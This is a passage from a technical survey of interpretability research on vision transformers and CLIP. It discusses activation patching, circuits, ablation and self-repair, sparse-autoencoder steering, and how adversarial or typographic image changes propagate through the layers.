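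This seems right as a criticism of the word "lock-in". Wang and Lu concede the point by defining lock-in only as a loss of control from the cue's original location, and they state that another intervention might still work at the same depth. They never replaced CLS or the tokens outside the cue, so their data cannot show whether such an intervention would work.

The counting experiments did separate lock-in from spread, at least for one task. After the early layers, B's own location no longer controlled the count. In the middle layers, changing A's token could still alter the count, but changing CLS could not. CLS took over only in the final layers. So in the middle layers, B's influence had left its original location but had not yet settled in CLS. If birds and backgrounds behave the same way, much of what Wang and Lu call lock-in would be the spread of influence to other tokens.

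Replacing the bird tokens, and separately CLS, at each layer after lock-in would test this on Waterbirds. A high R for the bird tokens alone would show that the water's influence had spread to them but not yet reached CLS, while a high R for CLS alone would show that it had reached CLS. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, warn that activation patching measures the effect of one component at a time and can hide interactions between them. Both scores might therefore be low if the bird tokens and CLS each held enough information about the water to determine the label, because the label would change only when both were replaced.

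The reply therefore weakens one piece of evidence for the third view, but it does not justify going back to treating where a concept can be read and where it is used as a single question. A concept that has spread over many tokens can still be readable from some of them and used from others.

### The routes a prediction depends on

Replacing whole tokens shows where a cue's influence lies at a given depth, but not which parts of the network pass it on to later layers. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues looked for these parts and the connections between them in a supervised ViT-B and a CLIP model in *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026). They treated each attention head and MLP as a node in a graph. Because every sublayer adds its output to the residual stream, the input to a later node is a sum of contributions from earlier ones, and each contribution can be treated as a separate connection. A circuit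 is the set of connections a task needs.

To find the circuit for "zebra", they took pictures of zebras and matched copies in which an image-editing model had painted over the animal. For each later node v, they computed the input

Σ over earlier nodes u [ i(u,v) × r(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) × r′(u) ]

where r(u) is the contribution of node u for the zebra picture and r′(u) is its contribution for the copy without the zebra. The switch i(u,v) is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. The search turns off one connection after another and leaves it off if the class score barely changes.

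In the supervised ViT, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified pictures of their class almost perfectly. The strongest competing method needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy. Most of the places where a class could be read are therefore not needed to recognise it. But these circuits cannot show how the network uses a background such as water, because both pictures in a pair have the same background, so the search has no difference in background to detect at the input.

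The circuits were also not unique. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class with different pictures, the overlap between circuits was 0.6 to 0.8, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit. For example, two circuits of 100 connections each that share 75 have an overlap of 75/125 = 0.6. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, meaning that several partly different routes can do the same job. Even the question of where a network uses a concept may therefore have more than one correct answer.

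In another experiment, Żukowska and colleagues studied the effect of written words. CLIP models often misclassify a picture when someone writes the name of another class on it. The researchers found the connections that carry this effect and reduced the activity that the text added along them. For large text, the share of pictures that the added word caused the model to misclassify fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Changes confined to early layers also worked, but changes to random circuits of the same size did not. The word's influence therefore passes through identifiable connections in early layers. The network may not have recognised the word by then, because suppressing the strokes of the letters would also prevent later layers from recognising it.

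In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) took the vector that the classifier uses to score each ImageNet class. They measured its cosine similarity to what each attention head of a ViT-B/32 adds to the CLS token, averaged over 200 images of the class, and kept the three most similar of the model's 144 heads. For "tabby cat", these heads were mainly in the final layers.

The researchers tested the heads by multiplying each head's output by a number s between 1 and −1. At s = 1 nothing changes, at s = 0 the heads contribute nothing, and at s = −1 they count against the class. With negative values, accuracy on the target class could fall to 0%, while the network still recognised most other classes. So a few late heads have a large effect on whether the network names a class.

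Su and colleagues take the late position of these heads as support for the ordered view. This is a weak test of that view, because they selected heads whose output already points towards a class score. If an earlier head detected whiskers and a later MLP turned its output into evidence for a cat, that head would score low even if recognition depended on it. The finding shows where attention writes the class into CLS in its final form. This agrees with the late takeover by CLS in the counting ViT. It is also compatible with the early routes for written words, since a word can begin to influence a prediction many layers before the class score forms.

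### Which concept a change has altered

The third view gives priority to experiments that change activations, but a change can alter the prediction in the expected direction without showing which concept it altered. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) gives an example from three language models that judged whether sums were correct. The researchers found a set of directions that could turn wrong answers into right ones, so the directions seemed to represent whether a sum was correct. On new examples, however, a probe on these directions could not tell correct sums from incorrect ones, although another probe could perfectly predict the model's upcoming answer. The directions represented that answer, whether or not it was right.

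The same ambiguity affects A's token in the counting ViT. Its middle-layer activations can change the count from 1 to 2, but they may represent the number of shapes, the presence of any other shape, or the total black area. Distinguishing these would require a probe for each property and pictures in which the properties don't all vary together, such as a picture of one rectangle and a picture of three squares with the same total area. Once a replacement has shown that a token matters, a probe can help identify what the token contains.

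## What it means when an internal change has little effect

Suppose an experimenter suppresses a "water" feature at block 6 of a ViT, and the "waterbird" logit falls by only 0.1. This small drop has several possible explanations. The network may not represent water at block 6, it may represent water there without using it, other parts of the network may contain the same information, or later blocks may make up for the loss. The three views of where concepts form favour different explanations. Under the ordered view, the concept forms at another depth; under the spread view, other parts of the network hold copies of it; and under the third view, the concept is readable at block 6 but not used there.

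### Four readings and how to tell them apart

An internal change may have little effect because the altered part of the network doesn't represent the concept, such as water. The simplest check is to compare that part's activations on a matched pair of pictures, one with water and one without. If the activations are the same, that part contains no information about the difference between the pictures. If they differ, a probe can test whether the difference tracks water over many pictures. A failed linear probe is weaker evidence of absence than identical activations, because the information may be there in a form that only a nonlinear layer can read.

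**The concept is present but unused.** A probe can detect the concept of water, but removing it doesn't affect the prediction, whether the experimenter removes it alone or together with other parts. Nobody can test every combination of parts, so this explanation gains support only as the alternatives are ruled out.

**Another part of the model may carry the same information.** Suppose the logit for "waterbird" is 5 points higher than the logit for "landbird", and two attention heads each contribute 3 points to this lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 2, so the label stays the same. Removing both puts "landbird" ahead by 1, so the label changes. Removing parts together can therefore reveal copies that single removals miss. In this example, measuring the lead would also reveal them, because removing either head lowers it by 3. But if a later unit responded as strongly to one head as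 to both, removing one would leave the lead unchanged, and this measurement would miss the copies too.

**Later layers compensate for the removal.** Suppose three consecutive sublayers add 4, 3 and 1 to a logit, for a total of 8. If the second is removed and the third responds by adding 3 instead of 1, the logit falls only to 7. The measured drop is 1, although the removed sublayer contributed 3 directly. To detect this, the experimenter can repeat the removal while holding the third sublayer's output at its original value. The logit then falls by the full 3, to 5. If the effect is small because copies of the removed information remain, the later outputs hardly change, so holding them fixed makes little difference.

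Most ViT blocks can be removed one at a time with little loss of accuracy, which fits any of the last three interpretations. To choose between them, researchers would need to remove several blocks together and hold the outputs of later blocks fixed, measuring the effect on one concept at a time.

### Evidence of repair in language models

Most research on repair concerns language models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when one attention layer was removed, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might encourage backups to form.

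Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

In the example above, this gives −1 − (−3) = 2. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

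Normalisation produces some of this repair without any backup. The models normalise the residual stream before computing their output, and removing a head usually shortens the vector, so normalisation scales up what remains. Suppose three sublayers contribute 40, 30 and 10 before normalisation, which divides the sum by 10 to give a logit of 8. If removing the second sublayer reduces the divisor to 9, the logit becomes 50/9, or about 5.6, instead of the 5 it would be with the divisor unchanged. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation can make up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. A standard ViT also normalises CLS before the classifier, so the same could happen there.

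Removing a component can also have little effect because another component that was opposing it then does less. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in the small language model GPT-2 Small that lowers a word's score if earlier layers already predict that word and it has appeared in the text. When the researchers removed the heads that predicted the word, this head had less to suppress, so the score recovered. Two such suppressing heads accounted for 39% of this recovery, called self-repair, in a task of completing sentences with the right name. Other heads contributed little at first and began to support the right name only after the removal.

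Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that repair is generally opposition that was already there. They gradually weakened the signal in one or two important neurons in four language models that judged whether statements were true. The contributions of 68 of 81 later units changed roughly linearly as the signal weakened. In the earlier example, the third sublayer would add 3 on its own, but the second sublayer's signal would reduce this by 2. Halving the signal would make the third sublayer add 2, whereas a true backup might keep adding 1 until most of the signal was gone.

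If they are right, the small drop of 1 correctly measures the second sublayer's total effect in the intact network, because the sublayer adds 3 directly and takes away 2 through the third. It would be a mistake to treat its direct contribution as its importance. However, the straight line held only within the normal range of activations, and the researchers chose the units because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood. There may also be a different explanation for the heads in GPT-2 Small that started to help only after a removal.

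Removing the main parts first can expose backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads of GPT-2 Small by importance and checked where eight known backup heads placed. In the intact model, a backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, not much better than chance. After the researchers removed the three main heads for the task and ranked the others by how much their importance grew, a backup ranked higher 94% of the time.

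### Is there repair in vision transformers?

These results are a reason to look for repair in ViTs, which have the same kind of residual stream, but they do not show that repair occurs there. No published study appears to have removed part of a plain ViT and measured how later sublayers change their contributions to the class score.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports the closest test. MambaVision is an image network that combines self-attention with another kind of layer for processing sequences. The researchers removed blocks in pairs and groups, and compared the effects with those of artificial changes of the same size that were unrelated to what the blocks computed. They made this comparison because any large change might trigger a response from later layers. They found compensation that depended on what the blocks computed, not just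 on the size of the change. But MambaVision's other kind of layer might be responsible for the compensation, so the result may not apply to ViTs.

Removing a single part of a ViT can also have little effect because some parts do harm. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads in a CLIP image encoder, one at a time, and tested the model on a retrieval task. Some removals improved the results, by up to 1.2% in average recall, and removing all the harmful heads together improved them further. A head that helps on some pictures and hurts on others could have an average effect near zero even if the network uses it all the time, so a small average effect is not enough to conclude that a part is unused.

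### Ranking concepts in video transformers

Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, ran into the problem of small effects when they tried to rank concepts by importance. Video transformers work much like ViTs, but their tokens cover short stretches of time as well as image patches. The researchers grouped similar neighbouring activations within each video into regions that extend over time, then grouped similar regions across videos and treated each resulting group as a concept. In a model that tracks hidden objects, early layers had concepts for position, middle layers had concepts for containers and collisions, and late layers had concepts that tracked objects while they were out of sight.

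The usual way to rank such concepts is to set the activations in one concept's regions to zero and measure the drop in performance. This works well for CNNs, but in the video transformers, masking a single concept hardly changed the output. Kowal and colleagues think this is because self-attention is robust to small changes.

They therefore masked many randomly chosen concepts at once, across all layers and heads, and repeated this thousands of times. For K trials, the importance of concept i is

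s(i) = (1/K) Σ (original performance − performance in the trial)

where the sum includes only the trials that masked concept i. Suppose concepts A and B are copies, and the model answers correctly as long as one of them survives, while concept C does nothing. Masking any one of them has no effect. But there are eight ways to choose which of the three to mask, and the model fails in the two that include both A and B. Over these eight trials, A and B each score 2/8, or 0.25. C was also masked in one of the failures, so it scores 1/8, or 0.125. The order is right, even though C gets some credit it does not deserve.

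Random masking improved the rankings more for some models than for others. Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by removing concepts in order of importance. If the least important concepts are removed first, a good ranking should keep performance high for longer. On this test, the score for VideoMAE, a model used to classify actions, rose from 0.300 with single masking to 0.607 with random masking of the same kind of concepts. The tracking model's score rose only from 0.274 to 0.284. They also used the method to remove unimportant heads from an action classifier, which raised its accuracy by 4.3% and reduced its computation by 33%.

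The procedure ranks concepts but doesn't explain why masking a concept alone had little effect. A concept can score highly because random masking removed its copies or because the masking disabled later layers that would have compensated for its loss. Masking a large share of the network also produces activations that never occurred in training. The scores are therefore more useful for deciding which concepts to study or which heads to remove than for locating where a concept forms.

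### How many features can steer CLIP

Changing one SAE feature is a much smaller intervention than removing a head, so small effects should be even more common. Joseph and colleagues used their steerability score to measure how common they are in the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32. For feature f, the score is

S(f) = average over pictures of Σ (P′(v) − P(v))²

where P(v) and P′(v) are the probabilities of word v before and after steering, and the sum runs over all words. Features for "tree" and "apache" had similar scores, although the second spread its effect over words such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

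For whole layers, Joseph and colleagues reported the share of features above a threshold of 0.10 and the share of the word list that steering could reach. About 10 to 15% of features in the deeper layers were steerable, similar to the share among ordinary neurons. Because each SAE has 49,152 features and the layer has only 768 neurons, the SAE provides thousands more steerable units. In a sample of a quarter of the last layer's features and a quarter of its neurons, steering the features reached about 550 words and steering the neurons reached about 50. The sample contained 64 times as many features as neurons, so each neuron reached more words on average.

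For the other 85 to 90% of features, repair by later blocks cannot explain much in the last layer, because there is little or no network left to do it. Limits of the test, such as gaps in the word list, may explain some of these cases. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some of the features may also not matter to CLIP's output. Steering a feature upwards shows only what it can do, so testing whether CLIP relies on it for ordinary pictures requires suppressing it.

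### Suppressing hair colour, backgrounds and written words

Joseph and colleagues also tested suppression on tasks with misleading cues. The cue was blond hair in CelebA, where the task was to recognise gender, and the background in Waterbirds. At each layer, they found the features that were more active on average when the cue was present and set them to zero. They used separate validation pictures to choose how large the difference had to be for a feature to be included.

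They made this choice in two ways. The strict version required high accuracy both overall and in the worst group. The relaxed version prioritized the worst group and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with layers numbered 0 to 11.

| Task | No suppression | Best strict result | Best relaxed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 86.7% (layer 9) |
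| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% (layer 2) | 36.6% (layer 5) |

Suppressing random features brought almost no improvement. Suppressing ordinary neurons helped a little on CelebA but not at all on Waterbirds. So the SAE features seem to isolate something about the cues that single neurons mix with other content.

Joseph and colleagues conclude that middle layers separate concepts best, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The strict CelebA accuracies differ by multiples of about 0.56 points, which would fit a worst group of 180 pictures. If so, the gain at layers 7 and 8 is six more pictures classified correctly, only one more than at layer 11. The pattern is clearer in the relaxed Waterbirds results, where worst-group accuracy rose by more than 10 points at layers 3, 5 and 6, but by less than 3 at layers 8 to 11. Each of these figures is the best result from several SAEs, so they are probably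 somewhat inflated.

At many layers, the strict Waterbirds results match the original model's overall and worst-group accuracy to two decimal places. This is probably because the search found no helpful set of features and left the model unchanged, so these matches are not evidence that removing background features at those layers has no effect.

In a typographic attack, a written word misleads CLIP. To counter this, the researchers suppressed 495 features in the last layer, about 1% of the total. The table compares this with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token to CLIP's text input.

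| Benchmark | No defence | Defense-Prefix | Suppressed features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 66% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| PAINT | 63% | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues' pictures | 54% | 83% | 79% | 88% |

Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 points. Suppressing written words at the last layer works, but the experiment does not show that this layer is the best choice, because the researchers tried no others.

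### Steering with a fallback

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, use SAE features to improve CLIP's classifications without labels. Their method, visual sparse steering, takes the CLS vector x from the last layer and finds its active SAE features. It strengthens them all by the same factor, and adds the resulting change to x. Before a final rescaling to the original length, the new vector is

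x + α(x − b) + αe

where b is close to the average CLS vector, α sets the strength of the change, and e is the SAE's reconstruction minus x. The best settings for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, give an α of about 1, which roughly doubles the distance between x and the average. On this dataset, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.5% for ViT-B/32 and from 64.0% to 68.1% for ViT-B/16.

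The term αe is the method's weak point, because a poor reconstruction pushes x in an arbitrary direction. Chatzoudis and colleagues measure this with the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = ‖e‖² / ‖x − μ‖²

where μ is the average CLS vector in the SAE's training data. An FVU above 1 means that the SAE does worse than simply guessing the average. When FVU exceeds a threshold, the method skips the steering and uses CLIP's original vector.

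One test of this fallback used a single SAE trained on three datasets. On aircraft pictures, which were not in those datasets, steering every picture lowered accuracy from 24.9% to 18.6%. With the fallback and the strictest threshold, the method steered none of these pictures, so accuracy stayed at 24.9%. The fallback worked less well on satellite pictures. The method still steered 54% of them, and accuracy was 30.4%, compared with 31.6% without steering and 30.8% when it steered them all. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will help.

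The equation also shows why the gains are weak evidence that individual features represent useful concepts. If the SAE reconstructed x perfectly, e would be zero and the method would only move x away from the average, which requires no features.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also tried strengthening only the relevant features, selected using the true labels of similar pictures. This raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 21.4 points, and they conclude that useful features exist but are hard to pick out. However, a comparable method that used the same labelled pictures without an SAE gained 20.2 points, so most of the improvement may come from those pictures. They are still right that an SAE learns features that help to reconstruct the activations, and that some of these may be irrelevant to the prediction. This is the "present but unused" reading applied to a single feature.

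### Is the best layer for steering the layer where a concept forms?

The results on CelebA and Waterbirds suggest that the best layer for changing a concept is not necessarily the layer where it forms. When the researchers allowed a small loss in the other groups, the best layer moved from 7 or 8 to 9 for blond hair, and from 2 to 5 for backgrounds. They had changed only how much damage to other content they would accept. The network was the same, so the layers where these concepts form cannot have moved.

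Experiments on written words in images also suggest that steering a concept successfully at one layer doesn't show that the concept forms there. Joseph and colleagues weakened the words' influence by changing the last layer, and Żukowska and colleagues did so by changing only early layers. If successful steering marked where a concept forms, the same kind of concept would have to form at both ends of the network.

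A layer is good for steering only if the concept is separate enough from other content there for an SAE to isolate it and can still affect the output. Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to suppress early, before they mix with other features, while more localised features such as blond hair separate better later. This plausibly explains why the best layers differ, but it concerns how cleanly a concept can be removed, which may change long after the concept has formed.

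Later layers can also rebuild what an early change removed, or amplify its side effects. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that steering only the last layer of ViT-B/16 gave 68.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while steering the last two gave 65.7% and the last three 59.4%, worse than no steering. They recommend steering the last layer and suggest that errors build up through the network. But they didn't test steering an earlier layer on its own, which might have worked just as well.

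Successful steering can still show that information is available by a given layer. In the relaxed Waterbirds test, suppressing features at layer 1 raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 30.8%. CLIP must therefore have some separable information related to the background by its second block, though that information might only be a bluish colour or a rippled texture. If steering at layer 1 had failed, that would not have shown that the information was missing.

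## Whether changes to an image fade or grow through the layers

An experimenter can change an image and measure how far the activations move at each block. If they barely move until block 9 and then move a lot, that alone doesn't establish that the last few blocks determine what the model recognizes in the image. A shift can grow steadily without any block playing a special role, and it can grow without affecting the prediction.

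### The relative shift

Let h(x) be a layer's activations for the original picture and h(x′) its activations for the altered one. The relative shift at that layer is

E = ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, used this ratio to follow small pixel changes through a CNN. They measured length by adding up absolute values, but the ratio works the same way with ordinary length. An E of 0.1 means the activations have moved by a tenth of their original length, so layers with different scales can be compared.

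Accuracy can stay the same while E grows. If the last layer's activations are (10, 0) for the original picture and (10, 6) for the altered one, E is 0.6, but a classifier that uses only the first number gives both pictures the same scores. Even a change that does affect the scores may not change the label, for example if it only reduces the right class's lead from 8 points to 3. E can also grow because its denominator, the length of the original's activations, shrinks. If a layer discards content that both pictures share, that length might fall from 100 to 50, and E would rise from 0.05 to 0.10 even though the difference stayed at 5.

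Steady growth can look like a sudden jump. Suppose E starts at 0.02 and every block multiplies it by 1.3. It reaches 0.04 after block 3, 0.16 after block 8 and 0.47 after block 12, so the last four blocks add about twice as much as the first eight.

The size of a change in the picture is also a poor guide to its size later on. Liao and colleagues studied adversarial changes, which are small pixel changes computed to mislead a particular network. They trained two denoisers to remove these changes before the CNN received the picture. For the larger changes computed on that CNN, the results were:

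| Picture given to the CNN | Remaining pixel difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Altered picture | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| After a plain denoiser | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| After a denoiser with skip connections | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

The second denoiser removed 62% of the pixel difference but did not improve accuracy. The CNN amplified the remaining difference, which Liao and colleagues call the error amplification effect. They therefore trained a denoiser to match the CNN's later activations instead of the original pixels.

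### Objects, colours and shuffled patches

Changes that people can name are easier to interpret than pixel noise. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) altered the activations inside an image generator to find visible patterns that made a ResNet-50 confuse two classes. The patterns that made it classify bees as flies contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network associates a bee next to colourful balls with "fly", so the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's prediction changed from "bee" with 55% probability to "fly" with 97%.

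The copy/paste test is useful because it uses ordinary objects such as a traffic light, whereas a synthetic pattern may work through details that people overlook. Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept, and their examples for each pasted object are the six pictures out of 50 on which it had the largest effect. They measured only the output, so the test cannot show at which layer a traffic light becomes evidence for a fly. A bee probably counts as some evidence for "fly" already, and the coloured lights may simply add to it, without any layer combining the two objects into a new concept.

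Rathjens and colleagues followed colour changes through the layers by recolouring objects in photographs and reconstructing the pictures from the activations at several stages. They used six filters, which turned an object red, green or blue, rotated its colours by 120 or 240 degrees, or removed its colour. They compared ViT-B/16 with DETR, a transformer that locates and labels objects. DETR processes the picture with a ResNet-50, followed by a transformer encoder and then a decoder.

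In DETR, the new colours were still visible after the ResNet-50, had mostly faded after the encoder, and were practically gone after the decoder. A green stop sign and a blue bus both turned red. In ViT-B/16, the new colours were still visible in reconstructions from the end of the network, and the average difference between reconstructions of the six recoloured versions was nearly constant across its stages.

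Dorszewski and colleagues found that colour labels almost disappear from a ViT's last layer, but they labelled only what each MLP adds, which left open whether the patch tokens still contain colour. The reconstructions show that the patch tokens do still contain a particular object's colour at the end of the network, so a ViT can represent "bus" without discarding the fact that this bus is blue.

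Colour also affects the ViT's predictions. When Rathjens and colleagues recoloured whole ImageNet pictures, ViT-B/16's accuracy fell, but recolouring did not affect DETR's detection performance. This comparison doesn't establish whether attention or convolution caused the difference, because the two networks also had different tasks and training data. The ViT learned to classify pictures from a dataset with about 18,000 classes, whereas DETR learned to locate objects from about 90 categories. Ignoring a bus's colour may help more when the task is to detect any bus.

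DETR also changed objects and scenes. In reconstructions from its later stages, a horse faced the other way, a person with a tie gained a suit, and a picture frame on a wall vanished. Some of this could come from the reconstruction network, which fills gaps with typical content. The researchers checked this by fine-tuning DETR and the ViT to preserve more of the picture. The reconstructions improved, but performance on the original tasks fell, which suggests the original networks had lost at least some of the missing detail.

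Rathjens and colleagues then changed the activations directly by replacing a random 20% of the tokens with noise. In the ViT, the noise stayed in the corresponding patches of the reconstruction, even after passing through all the blocks. In DETR, it blended into the rest of the image. A ViT's patches therefore seem to keep mostly their own content, as Ghiasi and colleagues also found. Rathjens and colleagues also switched off attention between patches, still letting CLS attend to them, and fine-tuned the network. It reached about 69% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76% for the intact ViT.

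If a ViT can classify pictures without exchanging much information between patches, it may not need the patches in the right order. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) shuffled the patches of ImageNet pictures, rotated each patch separately, or covered the centre with patches from the border. People could usually no longer recognise the object, but ViTs still classified the pictures far more accurately than the 0.1% expected from guessing, often with high confidence.

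The researchers also trained a ViT-B/16 only on shuffled pictures. It reached 79.1% on normal ImageNet pictures, about 5 points below the same network trained on normal pictures. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of the same classes, its accuracy was 17 points below the normally trained network's, a drop of nearly half. The network can apparently recognize most photographs from fur or feathers in separate patches, but a cartoon dog may have no fur texture.

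These results make the label "object" less certain for late features, because a feature that responds to dogs may respond to dog-like patches in any arrangement. A correct and confident class score is therefore weak evidence that the network has represented the object's overall shape. Qin and colleagues didn't measure individual layers, so their results cannot show where a ViT begins to use the arrangement of patches.

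### Changes too small to see

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) studied changes that, unlike recolouring and shuffling, people can hardly see. The study used a standard 12-block ViT and 500 pairs of original and altered pictures, covering 100 ImageNet classes. Each altered picture looked like the original but produced nearly the same final CLS vector as an unrelated target picture.

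Cosine similarity between the original and altered CLS vectors was high in layers 0 to 2, declined gradually in layers 3 to 8, and fell sharply in layers 9 to 11, while similarity to the target picture rose. The path between the two ends of this curve is more informative than the ends themselves, which are partly predetermined. CLS starts out identical for every picture, and the pixel changes were chosen to make it match the target at the end.

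Patch tokens avoid the first problem because they contain picture content from the start. In layers 0 to 2, between 80% and 100% of the patch vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their originals. That threshold is loose, because two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.8 still differ by √(2 × 0.2), or about 63%, of their length. In later layers, the attention and MLP outputs diverged considerably, but the skip-connection totals stayed more similar. A late block can therefore add very different content for the altered picture without erasing most of what earlier blocks added.

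Islam and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, a rough measure of importance, and looked for those in the top 2% only for the altered picture. These neurons made up 60 to 70% of the top group in late layers, but their share dropped sharply near the end. By this measure, the ViT came to rely on largely different neurons for the altered picture before the last blocks.

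The researchers conclude that the decisive changes are already present in the early layers in a hidden form, even though the activations look similar. This must be true in one sense, because later layers compute everything from earlier ones. But an early layer could contain the pixel pattern that later produces "tomato" without containing anything that corresponds to a tomato.

In preliminary experiments on CLIP, researchers tracked linear probes for shapes and colours as small pixel changes turned a classifier's answer for a lemon into "tomato". In layer 11, the last, the output of the "ovaloid" probe gradually fell and that of the "sphere" probe rose. The "sphere" probe's output did not change in layers 0 and 6. In another example, where the wrong answer was "banana", the "yellow" probe's output stayed the same in all three layers, as expected for two yellow fruits.

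These probes suggest that the change of shape happens after layer 6, though the "sphere" probes were less accurate in early layers and may have missed a change there. In the last layer, a "sphere" probe could also partly detect "tomato", since the two often occur together in pictures of fruit and vegetables. The researchers were not confident that each probe measured the intended concept, and they reported individual examples. Tracking "yellow" and "red" while the lemon's label changes to "tomato" would be a useful addition. If "red" rose in late layers although the pixels stayed yellow, the attack would have changed the representation of colour as well as the class.

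### Telling ordinary growth from unusual growth

The late change in the "sphere" probe and the late shift in CLS come from different networks and images, so they do not establish that the shift grows because a concept changes. The first step is to compare this growth with that of a harmless change to the image, to see whether it is unusual.

Two studies of CNNs compared adversarial changes with random noise. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (2019) reports that sensitivity to adversarial changes increased layer by layer, while sensitivity to random noise peaked at the third layer. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compared adversarial and random changes of the same initial size. In the third stage of a residual network, the random changes shrank and the adversarial ones grew sharply. The adversarial changes also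 lined up closely with the direction that the stage's last block amplifies most, but the random changes did not. The growth therefore depended on the direction of the change.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, turned the comparison with harmless changes into a test for each pair of neighbouring layers. Let d(k) be the squared distance between the original and altered activations at layer k, divided by the number of units. The growth from one layer to the next is

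A(k) = d(k+1) / d(k)

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers estimated an upper reference value for A at each step from harmless transformations, and then checked whether an altered picture exceeded it anywhere. In the earlier example, where the shift grows by 1.3 at every block, A would be 1.69 throughout if the length of the activations stayed constant. If harmless changes grew at the same rate, the test would flag none of the blocks, even though the curve of E rises steeply at the end.

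Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, only 3.6% of harmless pairs exceeded the reference value at any step, compared with 87.5% of adversarial pairs. The figure for harmless pairs is low partly because the reference value is based on harmless changes. Still, most adversarial changes grow unusually fast at some step. The largest value of A also accounted for 70% of the sum over all steps, which Yun and colleagues take as evidence that the growth is concentrated. This is less convincing, because the sum does not correct for steps at which every kind of change grows. If A were 20 at one step and 1 at the other eleven, the largest value would account for 65% of the sum, even if harmless changes grew just as much at that step.

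Unusual growth still doesn't show that a new concept has formed, as experiments in *SmoothShift* (2026) suggest. They used LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures and whose vision encoder uses patches 14 pixels wide. In one example, moving an attacked picture by three pixels restored the correct answer and brought the picture's activations closer to the original's. Moving it by 14 pixels, exactly one patch, helped much less. More generally, the attacks were particularly effective again at shifts of one and two patch widths.

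A three-pixel move barely changes any nameable property of the picture, so the shift probably grew because the exact arrangement of pixels inside each patch changed. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that ViTs tolerate the rearrangement of whole patches. The growth may end in a new concept, as the "sphere" probe suggests for the lemon, but it can start without one. To identify the layer where a concept appears, an experimenter would have to find both unusual growth and a change in a reliable probe's output on the same pictures, then replace activations to test whether the changed content affects the prediction.

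### Concepts without a recognisable picture

Another test is to use pictures with no content, since any concepts found must then come largely from the network or the method. *From Noise to Narrative* reports feeding 1.3 million pictures of random noise to a CLIP ViT, training an SAE on the activations at each layer, and then using ordinary photographs to name the resulting features. Many features had a clear theme, meaning that the 16 photographs that activated them most strongly had closely related labels. Steering with some of these features changed the predicted label of all 32 test pictures to the expected one.

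The features depended on the SAE as well as the ViT. Two sets of SAEs trained with different settings shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, only 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in deeper layers. The researchers suggest that the ViT represents many possible interpretations in its middle layers and narrows them to a stable set later. If so, the meaning of an ambiguous input is determined after layer 6, which would fit the results of the lemon-to-tomato probes.

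The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because middle-layer features may be harder for any SAE to recover consistently. People also found the middle-layer features in the residual replacement study harder to interpret. Measuring the overlap between SAEs trained on ordinary photographs would show how much of the dip is specific to noise. The themes are also less surprising than they seem, because a ViT arranges photographs partly by content, so even a direction found in noise may have similar photographs at its extreme end. The successful steering is better evidence that some of these directions affect the network's computation.

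In a second experiment, the researchers cut photographs into square pieces, shuffled them, and counted active features with SAEs trained on intact photographs. Shuffling increased the number of active features. The increase was largest at layer 6, where shuffling pieces of 28 by 28 pixels activated 38 more features on average. The middle layers may represent more possible interpretations of a shuffled photograph, or the SAEs may need more features to reconstruct unfamiliar activations.

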